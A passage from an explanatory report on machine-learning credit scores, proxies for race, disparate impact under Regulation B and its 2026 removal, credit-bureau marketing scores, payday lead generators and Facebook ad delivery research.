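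The applicants who lost out were those whom the traditional model would have accepted and Upstart rejected. They tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree or to apply from a computer. Rejected applicants who then borrowed elsewhere were more likely to run into trouble than Upstart's own borrowers, so the model seems to have detected some real risk. But age is a protected trait under ECOA, and college attendance differs by race.

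Di Maggio and colleagues found larger gains in counties with more minority residents, but this finding cannot show whether minority applicants in those counties were the ones who gained. Bakker and colleagues' work on VantageScore showed that using geography in place of people's actual race can be badly misleading. In an earlier draft, Di Maggio and colleagues conceded that it was "largely unknown" how closely the new data tracked information that could lead to discrimination.

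### Proxies, samples and reasons

A model that leaves out race, as the law requires, can still include it indirectly through a proxy, a variable that tracks race closely enough to substitute for it. Federal bank regulators had long warned lenders about proxies, usually citing an applicant's neighborhood as the example. Proxies are harder to spot in fringe data. Yu and colleagues pointed out that lower-income households with a smartphone were more likely than richer ones to go online mainly by phone. A model that gives higher scores to people who apply from a computer may therefore favor richer applicants, and in the United States that also means favoring some racial groups over others.

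A score's accuracy also depends on whose data was used to build it. Suppose a developer builds a score from customers of an expensive travel card, and a mortgage lender then uses it for applicants from every income group. The training data includes few people who rent in poor neighborhoods or work irregular hours, so the model has little basis for predicting which of them will repay. It may rate them all as risky because they differ from the cardholders who repaid.

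Lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons. An applicant who learns that her card balances are too high can pay them down, but if she learns that she scrolled too fast, she can only scroll more slowly next time, and the signal disappears if everyone does that. When a model combines thousands of variables, the lender may struggle to say which ones caused the rejection, and Robinson and Yu wondered whether lenders could meet this duty at all.

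Regulation B sets a standard for scoring systems, which it calls "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The developer must use an appropriate sample of applicants, aim to predict creditworthiness for a legitimate business purpose, follow accepted statistical methods, and recheck the system periodically. A lender whose system meets the standard may consider age. Not every lender has to meet it, but some bank regulators required it of the institutions they supervised, and Yu and colleagues wanted the CFPB to apply it to all the financial products it regulated. That would have forced companies like ZestFinance to test their claims properly. But the four requirements concern prediction, so a score could satisfy all of them and still put one racial group at a large and avoidable disadvantage.

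The CFPB privately examined one such model, Upstart's, and compared its approvals and interest rates with those of the traditional model. In 2017 it gave Upstart a "no-action letter" saying that it had no current plans to take action against the company over the model. The agency stressed that the letter did not endorse any variable or technique. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables. The agency needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without approval.

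### When prediction is not enough

In testimony to Congress in 2019, Rieke accepted Berg and colleagues' finding that phone type predicts default, but argued that lenders should not use phone type. He called such data a source of "statistical stereotypes". A lender can infer from an iPhone that its owner belongs to a group that is richer on average, but not that this owner has money.

He suggested starting from a test in 1997 guidance by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A variable passes if it is statistically related to loan performance and has an understandable relationship to the applicant's creditworthiness. Phone type meets the first condition. But if it predicts loan performance because it reveals income, the lender could ask about income directly and would then assess a well-paid Android user correctly.

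The German evidence weakens Rieke's view that such data was unlikely to help the people who most needed credit, because the footprint worked well for customers without a bureau score. Income can also be slow and expensive to verify. Rieke's case is strongest where the lender can get more direct information at a reasonable cost, often from bank account records. Rieke also tried to calm fears of a "Facebook credit score" by noting that Facebook prohibited the use of its data for credit decisions, even when a customer agreed.

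Upturn staff later developed the idea of looking for a fairer substitute. Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu of Upturn co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the fact that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well. Suppose two models have the same AUC and each approves half of all applicants, but one approves 30% of Black applicants and the other 38%. A lender that stops at the first model will not find the second. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued that companies in areas such as lending and housing should have a legal duty to search for and use less discriminatory models.

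### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

That argument draws on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In a typical case, challengers show that a lender's policy harms such a group more than others, and the lender responds that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The lender can still lose if another policy would meet that need with less harm.

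Robinson and Yu saw disparate impact as a powerful way to investigate computer systems that reinforce existing bias, because a regulator would not have to find a prejudiced person behind the software. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, but they presented the doctrine as a recent CFPB position that might broaden fair lending law. They were right that its legal basis was disputed. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it has never decided whether ECOA allows them.

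In April 2026 the CFPB reversed its position. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, removed the effects test and took effect on July 21. The agency now holds that ECOA does not permit disparate impact claims, a position it had never taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most opposed, and adopted it as written.

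The CFPB's main argument, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains, is that some other anti-discrimination laws contain language that supports disparate impact and ECOA does not. According to the law firm Winthrop, the agency also observed that the Supreme Court has not recognized such claims under every anti-discrimination law. Defenders of the old rule can reply that regulators had read the act to allow such claims for nearly half a century. A suit in federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to vacate the new rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law since 2024, so the CFPB's interpretation may carry less weight there than with the agency's own examiners.

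Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, or deliberately use a proxy to do so, and they must still explain rejections. Legal commentary on Mondaq advises them to keep testing for disparate impact, because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, but the companies on Robinson and Yu's list mostly served people seeking small personal loans. Much of those borrowers' protection against disparate impact now depends on state law.

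In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, one of the companies on the list and by then a student lender. The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. No court ruled on the allegations. A college's default rate has the same flaw that Rieke found in phone type, because it describes the applicant's former classmates rather than the applicant.

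## Credit records turned into marketing scores

A lender's scoring model affects only people who apply for a loan, but advertising influences who applies and for what. By 2014, the three national credit bureaus were selling advertisers scores built from the same records lenders used to judge applicants. Robinson and Yu called these marketing scores because companies used them to choose whom to advertise to, not to make final lending decisions.

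### From credit file to advertisement

Robinson and Yu used Equifax's Aggregated FICO Scores to show how a bureau could sell credit data to advertisers despite the FCRA's general ban on marketing with credit records. Equifax combined individuals' FICO scores through what it called a "micro-neighborhooding process". Each resulting score described a household or a small neighborhood, so the bureau could treat it as information that didn't identify any individual. Bureaus sold such scores for online and offline advertising on the condition that customers not use them to decide whether someone qualified for a loan.

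Suppose a bank offers one credit card with a low interest rate and another with a high rate and an annual fee. When someone visits the bank's website, a cookie connects the browser to a household, and the household's marketing score arrives while the page loads. The page shows the cheaper card if the score is high and the expensive one if it is low. A visitor with a good record who lives with someone who has a bad one may never see the cheaper card she could have had. She hasn't applied for it, so the bank hasn't rejected her and doesn't owe her an explanation.

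Equifax promoted its scores for this kind of use, including changing the page a visitor sees. Its CreditStyles Pro also let advertisers select households by bankruptcy, foreclosure and debts in collection. Experian sold a segment called "Credit Hungry Card Switchers". It also sold neighborhood credit statistics that buyers could narrow by ethnicity, gender and age, which Regulation B generally keeps out of credit scores.

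### What an average hides

How much an average conceals depends on how many people it covers and how much they differ. The scores in this table are invented.

| People covered | Individual scores | Average the advertiser buys |
|---|---|---|
| One adult living alone | 590 | 590 |
| A couple with similar records | 580, 600 | 590 |
| A couple with different records | 500, 680 | 590 |
| Eight adults on one street | 510, 540, 560, 590, 600, 610, 640, 670 | 590 |

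For the adult living alone, the average is that person's own score. It differs from each person's score by only 10 points in the first couple and by 90 in the second. But anyone who knows the second couple's average and that one of them has a score of 500 can work out that the other has 680. If one of them moves out, the next average will be the score of the one who stayed.

The street's average reveals little about any one resident's score, which protects their privacy. But an advertiser will still treat all eight residents as if they scored 590, including the one with 670. Averaging over a larger group therefore protects more people's privacy but also leads advertisers to misjudge more people.

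It is unclear which row best describes the Equifax product. Equifax said it offered the scores "at the household level", which Robinson and Yu took to mean a score for the people in a single home. Elsewhere they described the product as delivered at the "micro-neighborhood" level. Equifax may have averaged several neighboring households and attached the result to each of them. Robinson and Yu's complaint that such products came within "a hair's breadth" of identifying a person is fair if each score covered a single household, but exaggerated if it was an average of several.

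Credit bureaus had sold averaged credit data for years. In *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Thompson (2000) described how Experian and Equifax averaged the data over areas as small as a nine-digit ZIP code, which covers 5 to 15 households. Claritas, which sold Equifax's averages, withheld any figure that described a single household, which suggests it considered household data too revealing to release.

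### The law on credit records and marketing

Thompson's opinion concerned a third bureau, Trans Union (now TransUnion), which sold advertisers information about individuals from a marketing database covering 160 million people. A customer could order the names and addresses of everyone in an area who had, say, a mortgage and a loan from a finance company. Lenders regarded finance companies as a last resort, and Trans Union advised mortgage lenders to select people with finance company loans because they had often had credit trouble and tended to respond to offers.

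The FTC had brought its case in 1992. The outcome depended on whether the lists were "consumer reports", which a bureau may release only for purposes that the FCRA permits. Information from a bureau is a consumer report if it bears on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life, and if it is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job.

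In 1996 a federal appeals court agreed that marketing was not a permitted purpose, but it wanted evidence that lenders considered facts as basic as whether someone had a loan account. The FTC found that evidence in credit scoring models and elsewhere, and ordered Trans Union to stop. According to the FTC, the appeals court upheld the order. The company had already dropped some of its products in October 1997, when a new penalty of $2,500 per violation took effect. One of its managers testified that the risk now outweighed the reward.

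Trans Union lost even though its customers used the lists only for marketing, because lenders used the same kind of information to judge applicants. A bureau therefore cannot lawfully sell an individual's credit score to advertisers just by forbidding them to use it in lending decisions, so the legal case for marketing scores depends mainly on the averaging.

The bureaus' best authority on that point was *McCready v. eBay*, a 2006 case in which another federal appeals court ruled that a "consumer" under the FCRA must at least be an identifiable person. In the bureaus' view, an average for a household or a street identifies nobody. But FTC staff wrote in 2011 that information without a name may still be a consumer report if someone could reasonably link it to a particular consumer. The average for an adult living alone would probably meet that standard, but a staff interpretation does not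 bind the courts.

Robinson and Yu argued that marketing scores violated the spirit of the FCRA and contradicted the principle behind the Trans Union order. The order supports them less than they suggest. Thompson noted that Experian and Equifax sold averages but did not rule on whether this was legal. Robinson and Yu also described marketing scores as "far richer and more detailed" than other companies' data, a phrase Thompson had used for Trans Union's records on individuals. Their policy argument is stronger. Lenders give bureaus these records so that other lenders can assess risk, and averaging lets the bureaus profit from them in a market where the FCRA's protections may not apply.

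The FCRA does allow one kind of marketing with individual records, called prescreening. A lender or insurer can ask a bureau for a list of people who meet its criteria, such as a score above 700, but it must then make a "firm offer" to everyone on the list. Consumers can opt out. Lenders can attach conditions to the offer, which weakens the protection, and some commentators thought a firm offer differed little from a sales pitch. Still, a company that buys marketing scores does not have to make any offer at all. Two advocacy groups, U.S. PIRG and the Center for Digital Democracy (2014), told the FTC they feared that online scores were becoming a substitute for prescreening.

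### Why outsiders could not measure the effect

Robinson and Yu documented the products and explained how they could cause harm, but did not measure any harm. They worried that predatory lenders would use marketing scores to find vulnerable people, though they accepted that responsible lenders might use the scores to reach people they could help. Public examples of financial targeting online were rare.

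Comparing the advertisements a website shows to a rich person and a poor person is not a reliable test of whether they depend on income, because they may differ for other reasons. Websites rotate advertisements at random, an advertiser may run out of money between the two visits, and the visitors may appear to be in different places. Robinson and Yu cited research in which two identically configured computers on the same network ran the same search at the same moment and received very different advertisements.

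A researcher could try to average out this noise by simulating thousands of visitors, each with a browsing history that suggested a certain income. Advertising networks try to block simulated visitors, because criminals use them to collect money for fake clicks. The researcher would also have to guess which browsing habits each network associated with poverty. Even a clear difference in results between the simulated rich and poor visitors would not show that a bureau's score had caused it.

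For these reasons, Robinson and Yu wanted regulators to get the facts from the companies themselves. They suggested that the CFPB consider whether its authority over lending practices with a disparate impact allowed it to do this. That approach became harder to justify in 2026, when the agency removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

### The market for payday loan leads

Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), by Aaron Rieke and Logan Koepke, examined lead generators, a part of the problem that outsiders could test. These companies collect the details of people who want a loan and sell those details to lenders. They reportedly supplied as many as 75% of online payday lenders' customers.

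*Led Astray* illustrated the business with Becky, a fictional borrower in Philadelphia who searches for "need money to pay bills". She clicks on an advertisement, which costs the advertised website $10, and enters her bank account number there. The site sells her application for $75 to a larger lead generator, which sells it to a lender for $150. Becky borrows $500 and clears the debt three months later, after repaying $1,200. Meanwhile, both sellers keep selling her details to other companies. The prices were realistic, since a click on a payday loan advertisement could cost more than $10 and a lead could sell for as much as $200.

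According to Upturn, after an applicant had filled in the form, credit bureaus could add information that approximated the person's credit score, which would help buyers decide how much the lead was worth. Advertising networks could also use a rough credit score to choose who saw an advertisement.

To see where payday lead generators advertised, Upturn searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "need a loan fast" from internet addresses in Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont, which all had strict payday lending laws. Many payday loan ads appeared in each state, nearly all from lead generators. The researchers clicked on many of these ads and entered test data with a local address. The sites almost always accepted it, and one displayed the false claim that Pennsylvania let payday lenders charge any rate the borrower agreed to.

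This test avoided most of the obstacles that Robinson and Yu had described. The researchers only needed to show that these advertisements appeared in these states, not that two people saw different ones. They never supplied a working bank account, so they could not confirm that a lender would have made an illegal loan. The test also could not detect marketing scores, because a person who searches for "need money to pay rent" has already revealed her financial trouble, and an advertiser can find her without a credit bureau.

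### How Facebook chose who saw an advertisement

Four years later, Rieke and Miranda Bogen of Upturn joined university researchers to study the problem from the advertiser's side. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements. As paying customers, they could use the company's own reports to see who received the ads, so they did not have to simulate users.

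An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which of its members see the ad. It auctions each available space based on the advertiser's bid and its own prediction of how the user will respond. Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether this process could favor one group even when the advertiser had not asked for that.

They first ran the same advertisement to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. With the lowest budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw it were men, and with high budgets the share fell below 45%. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of those auctions.

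Facebook reported users' sex but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. Facebook reported where people saw each advertisement, which indicated their race. If 3,000 people in the first area and 1,000 in the second saw an advertisement, about 75% of the viewers were white. The researchers built a second audience with the races reversed to check that the result did not reflect a difference between the regions.

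Real job advertisements produced some of the largest differences in who saw them, although every advertisement had the same target audience. The viewers were 72% white and 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. For housing advertisements, the Black share of viewers ranged from about 51% to more than 72%.

Images seemed to explain much of this. In one experiment, Ali and colleagues made pictures so transparent that people saw only blank squares, though software could still read them. Facebook still delivered stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences, which suggests its software classified the images automatically instead of only learning from users' clicks.

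The study's percentages describe only the researchers' own advertisements, and it did not test credit advertisements or bureau scores. For lending, it implies that removing credit data from advertising would not guarantee that everyone saw the same offers. Facebook had recently agreed in a legal settlement to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. The settlement restricted what advertisers could choose, but the experiments showed that Facebook's delivery system could produce large differences in who saw an advertisement on its own.

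### The CFPB's abandoned proposal

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule on data brokers that addressed averaged credit data. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) cited "Knowing the Score" for examples of marketing scores. The agency was concerned that buyers could trace supposedly anonymous records back to individuals, and it asked for comments on three ways to address that risk.

| Option | When averaged credit data would still be a consumer report | Likely effect on a household score |
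|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever the same data about a named person would be | Covered |
| 2 | If it is linked or linkable to a consumer | Probably covered |
| 3 | If it is reasonably linkable to a consumer, a business uses it to make a decision about a particular consumer, or a recipient identifies the consumer | Covered if the CFPB adopted the whole option |

The first option was the simplest to enforce, but it would have cut off data for research, including the National Mortgage Database that federal agencies use to monitor the mortgage market. The third was meant to preserve such research. It listed data about a specific household or nine-digit ZIP code as examples of reasonably linkable information, and would have covered a company that used an average to decide whether to advertise to someone. Equifax's scores would have had difficulty passing either test. However, the CFPB said it might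 adopt only parts of this option.

The CFPB adopted none of them and, on May 15, 2025, under Acting Director Russell Vought, withdrew the whole proposal. In its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the agency said that much of the proposal did not match its current reading of the FCRA, that it was revising that reading, and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue many of the provisions. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA (2025), welcomed the decision, while EPIC (2025), a privacy group, condemned it. The notice left open whether selling averaged credit data is legal.

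It is also uncertain how widely the bureaus still sell these scores in 2026. The proposal in the Federal Register described them as current products but cited sources from 2000 and 2014. State law may now matter more to any bureau that still sells them. California's privacy act covers information that a company could reasonably link to a particular household, so a household average that falls outside the FCRA may still count as personal information there.
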